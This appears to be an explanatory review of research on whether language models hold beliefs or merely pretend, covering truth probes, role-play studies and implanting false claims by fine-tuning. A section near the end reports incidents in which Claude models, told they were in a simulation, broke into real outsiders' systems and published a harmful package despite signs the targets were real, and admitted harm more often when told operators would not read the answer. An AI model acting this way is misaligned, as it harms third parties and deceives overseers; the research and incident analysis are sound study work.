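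Herrmann and Levinstein designed their four standards to distinguish a representation of truth from other patterns in the network, not to distinguish belief from imagining or pretence. Their paper comes closest to addressing pretence when it discusses how beliefs change over time. A model's beliefs could change during training, as its weights change, or during a conversation, as it takes in new text. They leave open what standard such changes should meet.

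### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to tell true from false statements from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher labels statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" as true or false. She runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one stage of processing, often at the last word. She trains the probe on some of these recordings and tests it on the rest. The probe never receives the statement itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes the claim they are considering.

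Real models have thousands of activations at each stage, but suppose there were only two. If the first is usually higher for true statements and the second for false ones, the probe might learn to subtract the second from the first. For "The cup is full", activations of 4 and 1 would give a score of 3. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e⁻³), converts this score into a probability of about 95 per cent that the statement is true. Activations of 1 and 4 would give about 5 per cent. Researchers call the direction in which the score rises a "truth direction".

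If the probe does well on new statements, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth in that set of statements, but it need not be truth itself. Researchers can use only settled facts, and most settled facts are also easy to check online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people in the West. A probe could be detecting any of these properties instead.

Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built using statements without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about the same as guessing. This happened even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

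One possible reason is that the probes were detecting likely text. A model learns by predicting words, so its activations have to carry information about which words go together. "Paris", "capital" and "France" often appear together, and a probe that relied on this might also give a high score to the false sentence with "not" in it. The difference between likely text and true text is even sharper in fiction. After a story has established that all cats bark, "Rex the cat barked" is a natural next sentence. A probe that measured how well a sentence fits the preceding text would score it as true, whether or not the model treated the story as fact.

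Looking for coherence instead of accuracy doesn't solve the problem. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a truth direction without labelling any statements, by requiring the scores to be logically consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many things besides belief are consistent in this way, including what is true in some other possible world. The contents of Nichols and Stich's possible worlds box describe such a world, so a probe found by this method could be detecting a model's equivalent of pretence.

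The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the truth direction seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. Better methods might still find a common pattern. For example, probes work better at later stages of processing when sentences have more parts, perhaps because a model has to assess "A" and "B" before it can assess "A and B".

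To test for use, researchers change a model's activations and see how its answers change. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, and shifted its activations along the supposed truth direction. If a shift like this makes the answers systematically worse, the model was probably relying on what the researchers changed. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should recommend the newspaper instead.

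This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it rules out information that the model carries but doesn't use. It doesn't rule out pretence, since a model writing a story in which all umbrellas leak might also have a character take the newspaper.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Other researchers look for beliefs in what models do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single hidden number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

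- Medicine: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age, weight and blood pressure history.
- A social game: whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given a transcript of the game so far.
- Social science: which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 prompts. In one, the model had to give a probability, and in two it had to choose from five levels of likelihood. The other 13 required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these set the terms of the decision in one of three equivalent ways. For instance, the model might be told to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least a third, to decide whether to accept a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one otherwise, or to treat a missed case as twice as bad as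 a needless test. Someone who only wants the best average result should use the same threshold, a probability of one third, in all three.

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden degree of belief z and assume that it affects each decision as follows:

logit Pr(act) = a + b·logit(z)

Pr(act) is the probability that the model acts, for example by screening the patient. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 50 per cent and negative when p is lower. Smolin and Wilder estimate a and b separately for each decision prompt. They require b to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes the model more likely to act.

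Suppose a is 2.2 and b is 2. The model is equally likely to screen the patient or not when logit(z) is −a/b, or −1.1, which means a degree of belief of about 25 per cent. It screens the patient 90 per cent of the time if z is 50 per cent, and 10 per cent of the time if z is 10 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder then inferred z from a model's three judgements of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and did the same in reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50 per cent) and explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions for any model.

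The strongest models also remained predictable when Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two domains and tested it on the third. For the best of them, the model's stated probability alone recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive performance. Weaker models responded more to wording. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder think even these models may have something like degrees of belief, without acting on them as instructed.

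### Would a sustained pretence pass?

These results are good evidence that a strong model's answers about a case have a common source, but they do not show that the source is belief. If all 16 prompts also told the model to play a film doctor who is convinced that the patient is ill, a capable model could report a probability of 90 per cent, recommend screening and accept the bets. A z of 0.9 would predict all of this. Similarly, we could predict most of what a defence lawyer does in court from the assumption that the client is innocent, whether or not the lawyer believes it.

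Nobody told the models in the study to play a doctor, so pretence is not the obvious explanation of the kidney results. The Werewolf case is less clear, because the prompts included an instruction to imagine casting the final vote of the game, and a player is a werewolf only in the game. The model's answers could come from a belief with an operator, "in this game, Jamie is a werewolf", or from pretence, and the same z would predict them either way.

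A better test would include questions from outside the pretence. After the film doctor had answered, a researcher could tell the model that filming was over and ask about the patient again. If the z inferred from the doctor's answers no longer predicted the model's answers, it probably described a pretence. The 16 prompts vary the decision, but none of them ends the pretence. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

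### Weights, labels and patterns of use

A model that treats some claims as true and others as pretended might store the two kinds separately, label them differently or use them differently, as a person might.

The division between a model's weights and its context doesn't match the one between belief and imagination, even though the weights seem to store lasting beliefs and the context temporary premises. The context often contains facts, such as a user's name or this morning's news, and the weights contain a great deal of fiction. A model that has learned where Sherlock Holmes lives needs some way to keep this apart from what it has learned about real detectives.

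A label could do this, and there is evidence that models use a related kind of label. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how three models track what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers asked the models questions such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" If neither character could see what the other did, the right answer to a question about what one believed was in the other's container was "unknown".

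The models seem to answer in two steps. As a model reads the story, it gives each character, container and drink an internal marker for whether it came first or second. It stores the markers for Carla and the cup together with the word "coffee". When asked about Carla and the cup, the model uses their markers to find the drink's marker, "second drink", and then uses that marker to find the word itself. The researchers call each of these two steps a "lookback".

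They tested this on 80 examples by copying activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose one story has beer as its first drink and coffee as its second, and the right answer to the question about it is "coffee". In another story, the right answer is "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied activations from the end of the run on the tea story into the run on the coffee story at a late stage of processing, the model answered "tea". When they copied them at an earlier stage, it answered "beer", because the earlier activations carried "first drink" rather than "tea".

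The models also form a marker for who can see whom. Replacing the activations for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe" changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink the character would have seen.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can tie a claim to a character and that this link controls its answer, much as the operator "in the story" limits what a reader concludes. They are weaker evidence that a model has a label distinguishing belief from imagination. The markers record who did what and in which order, not what attitude anyone has. The characters in these stories are also either right about a drink or know nothing about it, so a model doesn't need to separate a false belief from the facts. The experiments also concern only the beliefs a model attributes to characters, not its own. A similar mechanism might bind a claim to a speaker, a novel or a game,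 but the experiments did not test that.

A model may have neither a store nor a label for pretence. The same activations for "the cup is full" might lead to one output after a request for a story and another after a request for facts. A probe that read those activations would give the same score both times.

### Who would the believer be?

A person keeps the same beliefs at work, at a party and at home. It is less clear what holds a language model's beliefs, because many conversations use the same weights at once. Until researchers decide this, they do not know which conversations count as settings for the same believer, so they cannot test whether its beliefs are independent of setting.

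The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), uses the term "quasi-belief" for what we can attribute to a system from its behaviour, without deciding whether it really believes anything. He then asks what has the quasi-beliefs. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain why he rejects two obvious candidates, the trained model and the hardware. The trained model is an abstract object that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. As for the hardware, a conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations.

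Another candidate is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world may run the cart, but the shopper can rely on it as a single thing. Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, which continues even if the company switches the conversation to a different model halfway through.

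Beckmann and Butlin think that switching to another model brings in a new mind, if these models have minds at all. They rely on an experiment in which the model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude wrote the first word, its activations already represented "rabbit", and that representation guided the rest of the line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the plan, and it might end the line with "habit". The plan survives when the same model continues on a different server, because the model rebuilds almost the same activations from the text.

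Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas. A persona is a character with broadly consistent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that companies train their models to be. On the "instance-persona" view, a new believer appears whenever the persona changes within a conversation. On the "model-persona" view, a persona is a single believer across all of a model's conversations.

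Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with a persona called Aura, which claims to be conscious and can emerge in long conversations about a model's own experience. They took such a conversation with Qwen 3 32B and shifted the activations stored from its earlier replies towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. When they asked "Who are you?" ten times, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one always called itself a "language model". So a persona depends partly on stored activations as well as the words of the conversation, though they describe this result as preliminary.

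Each view has awkward consequences. On the instance-persona view, Aura begins its existence with access to the assistant's earlier thoughts. On the model-persona view, one believer could hold contradictory beliefs, because two users might tell Aura opposite things about the same event. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison is not very close, because a person who changes her mind gives up the earlier belief, while Aura could keep both beliefs, since neither conversation affects the other.

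What counts as pretending also depends on what we take the believer to be. If the believer is the virtual instance, a model that starts to call itself a ghost has either changed its mind or begun to pretend. If the believer is the persona, Aura may believe something the assistant does not, without either of them pretending. Beckmann and Butlin think some roles are too shallow to count as personas. For example, an assistant asked to play Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, much as a child pretending to eat a plastic biscuit refuses to swallow it.

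Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much a model's degree of belief depends on the particular conversation. They had two models reason about 30 cases in each domain without stating a probability. For each case, they sampled five different pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each one. If the weights and the case alone fixed the degree of belief, the answers should not depend on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. In a related test, answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers given after another. The degree of belief therefore seems to depend on both the trained model and the conversation.

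### Talking a model out of 2 + 2 = 4

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how firmly models hold on to basic facts. They define core beliefs as convictions that people tend to keep even when they cannot answer an argument against them, because so many other beliefs depend on them. They tried to talk eight models available in October 2025 into five false claims: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. They then repeated the test with eight successors from February 2026.

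Each conversation began with the model rejecting the false claim. The researchers then applied four kinds of pressure over up to 20 turns. They argued that the model had no real knowledge, only patterns from its training data. They appealed to friendship and trust, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. They offered no specific evidence for the false claims. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the claim or openly suspended judgement in at least one of five runs.

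Every model gave way. The eight October models usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship and trust were enough to persuade all of them. Some of the February models resisted these appeals but gave way after longer arguments about whether they could know anything. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five facts did not function as core beliefs under these conditions.

The result shows that the models could give way, but not how often, because one run out of five was enough to count. Counting suspended judgement together with endorsement also makes the result look more dramatic than it may be. Someone who accepts that she cannot check any of her sources has some reason to suspend judgement, even about the Moon landing. The researchers did not try the same arguments on people or compare the five facts with less central ones.

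The models might also have been pretending. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described the horizon as an edge and the sun as a lamp circling overhead. A believer might draw such conclusions, but so might a child playing a game of make-believe. The researchers told the models not to just entertain the claim, and excluded answers that were openly hypothetical. They accept that a model could still have been pretending or supposing without saying so.

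A researcher could test for pretence by changing the subject. Asking a model that had just agreed that 2 + 2 = 5 to add up a restaurant bill would show whether the new claim affected anything outside the argument. Starting a new conversation would test whether the trained model had changed. The arguments did not change the models' weights, and each of the five runs began in a new conversation, with the model again rejecting the false claim. If the believer is a single conversation, it may have given up a belief, but the trained model was still disposed to say that 2 + 2 = 4.

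## What happens inside a model that plays a role or reads a story?

A model that agrees that 2 + 2 = 5 may have come to believe it or may only be playing a role. Two research teams tested whether role-play changes more than a model's output, using truth probes, which classify statements as true or false from the model's activations. One team found that the classifications of some claims reversed within a single conversation, while the other found little change.

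### Truth readings that change sides

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 models, mainly the largest, 27B. They wrote two kinds of yes-or-no questions. General questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", had nothing to do with the conversation. Topic questions were about its subject. For a conversation about machine consciousness, one topic question was whether the model experiences qualia, meaning subjective experiences.

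The researchers ran the model twice on each question, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded its activations as it processed that word. This let them see how the model represented both the right and the wrong answer, whichever it would have given. They trained a probe on general questions to tell right answers from wrong ones, and summed up its scores as a margin:

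margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. If "No" is the factual answer to the question about qualia, and "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2 after a conversation, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe now rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

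In the researchers' first test, a user announced that it was "opposite day", as in the children's game, and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed. The margin became negative even for general facts, and a similar probe for ethical questions also reversed. The model is very unlikely to have lost its knowledge of basic science in three exchanges, so the probe had probably been detecting which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

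To separate the two, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe to pick out the factual answers to the general questions, both with and without the opposite-day instructions. They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the chatbot's side. In one, published by other researchers, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The second conversation is a useful check because the right answers are less open to dispute.

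Even with the new probe, the margin became negative for the topic questions in both conversations but stayed roughly the same for general facts. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
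|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong but still answered 95 per cent of the general questions correctly. This alone does not show whether it was pretending, because someone who came to believe in chakras and someone who only played a guru would both keep their beliefs about sound and space.

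In a third, more revealing script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and Gemma processed both sides. After a few turns, its truth readings switched back and forth with the side it was playing. A debater who argues both sides of a motion does not normally change her beliefs each time she switches. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings follow the role, and that the model's underlying knowledge or "beliefs" have not fundamentally changed. Someone who thinks each persona is a separate believer could reply that each debater held a steady belief.

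The researchers also tried to end the role by adding an exchange to the chakras conversation. The user said that the model had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to review its replies, and the model listed what was wrong with them. The readings moved a long way back towards the right answers but did not fully recover. Children usually drop the premises of a pretend tea party more completely when they stop playing. Oddly, the margin for general facts also shrank, although Gemma still answered 94.8 per cent of those questions correctly. The researchers suggest that playing a critic of its own work may have made the model less confident.

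### After a story

In two further tests, a user asked for a science fiction story and the model's reply contained one. The researchers then asked their questions. The truth readings barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model also named Gemma became conscious, but much less than after the conversations.

This resembles the way people keep what they read in novels separate from what they believe. But there were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in more than being labeled fiction. The questions came after each story had ended, so the model could answer as itself, whereas in the chakras conversation they came while it was still playing the role. Researchers could test whether the fictional label explains the difference by putting the same questions to a character in the middle of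 a story. If the readings reversed there too, the story being over would matter more than its being fiction.

The readings reversed somewhat less strongly in the smaller 12B version of Gemma and changed little in the 4B version. The 4B model may adapt less to its role, or it may be worse at following a long conversation. The opposite-day result also appeared in another company's model, Qwen3 14B. But with no conversation, that model answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly, about the same as guessing, so the researchers could not use it to test the longer conversations.

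Lampinen and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested few conversations and concepts, and they do not know what mechanism produces the changes. Asking a question may itself alter the role the model is playing. Because they read the activations after the answer was in place, they cannot show that these activations cause the model's answers.

They ran a separate causal test using activations from just before the answer. They found a direction that normally made "Yes" more likely and pushed the activations along it. After the chakras conversation, this push made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to the questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it worked roughly as expected. The same change to the activations can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so it is risky to assume that a truth direction always means the same thing.

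### Fifteen characters from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether a model that plays Charles Darwin also represents his mistakes as true. It compares false claims that Darwin could have accepted in 1882, such as that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with equally false claims that he would have rejected.

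The researchers studied 15 personas. Ten were historical people, including Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each one, they generated 120 false claims that the persona would probably have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics that it would have rejected. Because the topics are similar, a probe that only detected old-fashioned subjects should respond to both sets alike. The main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and they repeated the central tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

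They induced the personas in four ways:

- Prompting: instructions told the model who it was, how it spoke and what it could not know.
- Examples in context: up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical facts in the first person, without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning: the model trained on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training: the model trained first on replies that followed a written description of the character's voice and worldview, and then on descriptions of itself as that character.

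For comparison, they included models with "emergent misalignment", a side effect in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Prompting alone made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but the probe's truth readings fell for every kind of statement, including the character's false beliefs and simple facts that were true in all periods. They fell least for claims the character would have believed. On the probe's raw scale, the gap between the false claims the character would have believed and the other false claims widened by 0.86 under prompting and by 0.46 with 32 examples in context.

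Some of the gap produced by examples in context has little to do with the particular character. In one comparison on Llama, facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, facts about the other personas 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts about unrelated subjects 0.33. The examples also induced the personas less reliably. With 32 examples, Llama identified itself as the character only about half the time.

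Sturgeon and colleagues then tested how the models behaved. In one test, they put a false claim into a model's earlier reply and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama after the three kinds of training. A shift of 0 means the truth reading did not change, and a shift of 1 equals the distance between typical false and typical true statements.

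| Training | Shift in the truth reading | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 to +0.20 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Models given only a prompt or examples in context defended the character's false beliefs even less often than the fine-tuned models did. The fine-tuned models often withdrew a claim while staying in character. This might partly be good acting, since the instructions for Darwin describe him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty. Modesty can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned models defended claims that were true both in the character's time and now 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for false claims that the character would have rejected.

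Character training had deeper effects. Besides defending old mistakes, these models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama did. A model that was only playing a character would deny them too, so the denials alone are weak evidence that the model's view of the facts had changed. The truth readings add some support, but how much depends on the probe. At the later of two stages of processing, the shift was 0.20 with a probe retrained on each new model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 when the researchers kept the original probe's direction but recalibrated its scale for the new model. All three shifts are in the same direction, but they differ too much to show how far the model's view had moved.

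The rows of the table are not strictly comparable, either. The shift for character training is how far the character's false beliefs moved relative to the matched false claims, while the other two are direct changes. The figure for emergent misalignment also comes from different statements, which denied historical atrocities or praised people responsible for them. That figure is still striking, because the medical training had nothing to do with history. When the researchers gave Llama the same amount of training on answers written in character as Ada Lovelace, the shift was 0.17, compared with 0.44 for emergent misalignment.

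The model with emergent misalignment defended false claims on all 13 subjects tested, including ordinary facts about cities and mountains, for which its truth readings hardly changed. It also defended misaligned falsehoods more often than true statements (56 against 35 per cent). Some of this looks like a general unwillingness to back down, so defending a claim is a poor test of belief unless the truth reading has moved as well. The fine-tuned personas did defend claims with high truth readings more often than those with low ones (about 27 against 7 per cent).

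Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary role-play selects a character the model already contains, and that emergent misalignment changes how the model represents the world. They acknowledge that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

### Why did only one study find reversals?

The two studies differ in almost every part of their method.

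| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | Answers to questions about the conversation's own topic | False beliefs from the character's period |
| Where they read the activations | At "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | At the end of a statement in the user's message |
| How they trained the probe | On questions with right and wrong answers, with and without opposite day | On plain true and false statements |
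| What they compared | The right and wrong answers to the same question | A false claim with typical true and false statements |

The choice of claims probably matters most. By the end of the chakras conversation, the model had apparently spent several turns asserting what the questions asked about. A prompt that describes Darwin need not mention the aether, so the model has to infer that he might have accepted it. This makes the claims about Darwin's period more like Gemma's general questions, for which the readings also changed little.

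Where the activations are read could also matter. The model may represent a "Yes" in its own reply as the right thing to say in that role, while a statement in the user's message doesn't commit the model to anything. But when Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in the model's own turn, their results did not change significantly. Position alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, though a bare statement still differs from an answer to a question.

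Another possible explanation for the reversals is the way the researchers trained their probes. The Gemma probe was trained on opposite day to ignore one kind of gap between the true answer and the expected one. In that game, the model has to use the true answer to work out its opposite, whereas a model playing a guru can say what a guru would say without working it out. The probe may therefore track the true answer in opposite day but not in role-play, in which case the reversals would show what is true in the role rather than what the model takes to be true outside it.

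Model size does not help explain the difference. Larger Gemma models changed more, so based on size alone, Llama 3.3 70B should have changed at least as much. A direct test would be to have a model play Darwin in a long conversation about the aether, and then to score the same claims with both probes. If the scores from both probes reversed, the difference would probably come from the length and topic of the conversation. If only the scores from the Gemma-style probe reversed, the difference would come from the measurement.

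### Does known fiction have its own signature?

A model might mark a claim as fictional, or as part of a role, separately from whether it is true or false. Sturgeon and colleagues found something like this. They trained a probe to tell false claims a persona would have believed from false claims it would have rejected. The probe was right 95.2 per cent of the time, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, so it was using different information.

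This could be a label for what the character would endorse. But one set of claims contains superseded theories and common mistakes of the period, while the other includes invented historical events. A probe could learn to tell old theories from inventions without the model representing anyone's point of view.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", with claims that nobody had made before, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Bikini Bottom comes from a popular cartoon, so it probably appeared in a model's training data. Norminsk and Jamoates are made-up names. The study also used true and false statements, and its statements covered cities, medical treatments and the meanings of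 words.

They tested 21 models from four families. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it twice, once with fictional statements counted as true and once with invented ones. Each time, they checked how many of the actually true statements it stopped recognising. The probes lost few in either case: under 2 per cent for cities, 4 per cent for medicine and 8 per cent for definitions. If fictional statements had been thoroughly mixed up with false ones, counting them as true should have shifted the boundary much more.

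The models' answers changed far more. The researchers gave models 100 fictional or invented statements, then asked whether a real fact was true, false or neither. The table gives the median share of facts previously called true that models no longer called true. The two figures for invented statements are for names spelled like real words and names spelled like fictional ones.

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Definitions |
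|---|---|---|
| All fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Only those true within their fiction | 17% | 29% |
| Invented | 51% and 53% | 49% and 67% |

Known fiction thus disturbed the models less than unfamiliar inventions did. A model may have recognised Bikini Bottom as part of a cartoon and kept it apart from real geography, but had no such clue about Norminsk. Familiarity alone could also explain the difference, since the models' word predictions suggested that the fictional claims were more familiar to them than the invented ones. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models recognised the claims as fiction or had merely seen them before.

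A fact also counted as lost if the model answered "neither true nor false", so a lost fact is not always one the model came to treat as false. A page of nonsense about cities might lead a model to give that answer about a real city. Many of the lost facts were also ambiguous or technical. For example, Lima is a city in Ohio as well as in Peru.

These results show that probes can handle fictional statements as a group and that a model can more easily keep familiar fiction from spreading, but they don't establish that models have a general label for fiction. A better test would give a model the same new sentence as news, as part of a novel and as a line in a game, to hold wording and familiarity constant. If one direction in the activations distinguished the novel and game versions from the news version whatever the subject, and changing it altered how the model used the sentence, that would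 be good evidence of such a label.

### Acting on "this is only a simulation"

Most of these experiments examine what a model says or represents, but in some recent incidents a premise also affected what models did to real computer systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes four cases from security exercises. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but the exercises were connected to the real internet by mistake, and the models broke into outsiders' systems.

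A separate case arose in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so this was not the same mistake.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's reports of them. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

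The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful package in a public software library. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. When real security companies installed the package, the model treated them as scripted characters in the exercise. Anthropic later showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, without the history of the task. These copies judged that 79 per cent of the evidence came from real systems. During the task, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

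The premise resembled a belief in some ways. Mythos 5 used it to interpret new events and acted for hours as if it were true. The model also had some reason to accept the premise at first, because it was in the instructions and many of the model's training tasks really had been simulations. Poor sensitivity to evidence does not rule out belief, since people also cling to convictions they could revise.

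But if the premise had been guiding the model's actions as a belief does, weakening the premise should have changed those actions. Anthropic reran the model from a point just before it settled on its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs. Only a flat statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22 per cent of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to publish it.

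Supposition fits less well, because it leads only to a conditional belief, such as "if this were a simulation, nobody would be harmed", whereas Mythos 5 acted as if this were a simulation.

Acceptance, in Bratman's sense, explains more. Mythos 5 may have kept the premise because the task required it, as a lawyer treats her client as innocent in court. The model sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not its surroundings were real, but it did not do this when considering a harmful step. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent when given three turns earlier. The model seems to have continued as much because of its own recent activity as because of any view about the internet.

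If this was acceptance, it was reckless. Bratman's couple assume that their roof will be expensive because underestimating the price could ruin them. For Mythos 5, the dangerous mistake was to treat real systems as simulated, so the cautious assumption was that they were real.

A person who only accepts a premise can also usually say what she really thinks. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when a question came with a promise that its operators would not read the answer, but the share of such admissions rose only from 13 to 27 per cent. Anthropic also used tools that turn activations into words or short descriptions. In 19 per cent of the steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, these descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. The tools can produce false output, and the company treats their results as weak evidence. It is also possible that the model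 wishfully came to believe what would let it finish the task, but kept some doubt.

An unreleased research model behaved more like a believer, because what it took to be real affected what it did, even though it weighed the evidence badly. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. Later it recognised its target's name as that of a real company and stopped the attack. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of runs. But inserting a statement into its reasoning that the target was real made it stop every time, and when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated, it never stopped.

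Claude Opus 4.7 did not rely on the premise, and its mistake was about what the exercise allowed rather than what was real. When asked during its attack whether the target was a real company, it said yes 89 per cent of the time, but it usually assumed that it had permission. Evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which it touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent.

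Anthropic asked its follow-up questions while the models were still doing their tasks. Asking them after the tasks ended would better distinguish acceptance from belief, because acceptance normally ends with the task.

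## What changes when a false claim is trained in?

Researchers can train a false claim into a model's weights instead of only stating it in the context. They can then check whether the model uses the claim like the rest of its knowledge or more like a premise for a task.

The main method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which further trains a model on generated texts that treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model on the false claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C). The usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C).

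The researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. Bakers in that world also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. Another language model then planned kinds of documents that could mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and wrote and revised 40,000 documents. The researchers put a marker at the start of each document, added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions.

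Models trained only on paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about the claim much as models trained on varied documents did, but they used the claim much less in other tasks.

### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues tested 24 claims in four grades of plausibility. The model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end, separates two of the grades.

| Grade | Number of claims | Example |
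|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square) |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted not to) |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 (the government fell) |

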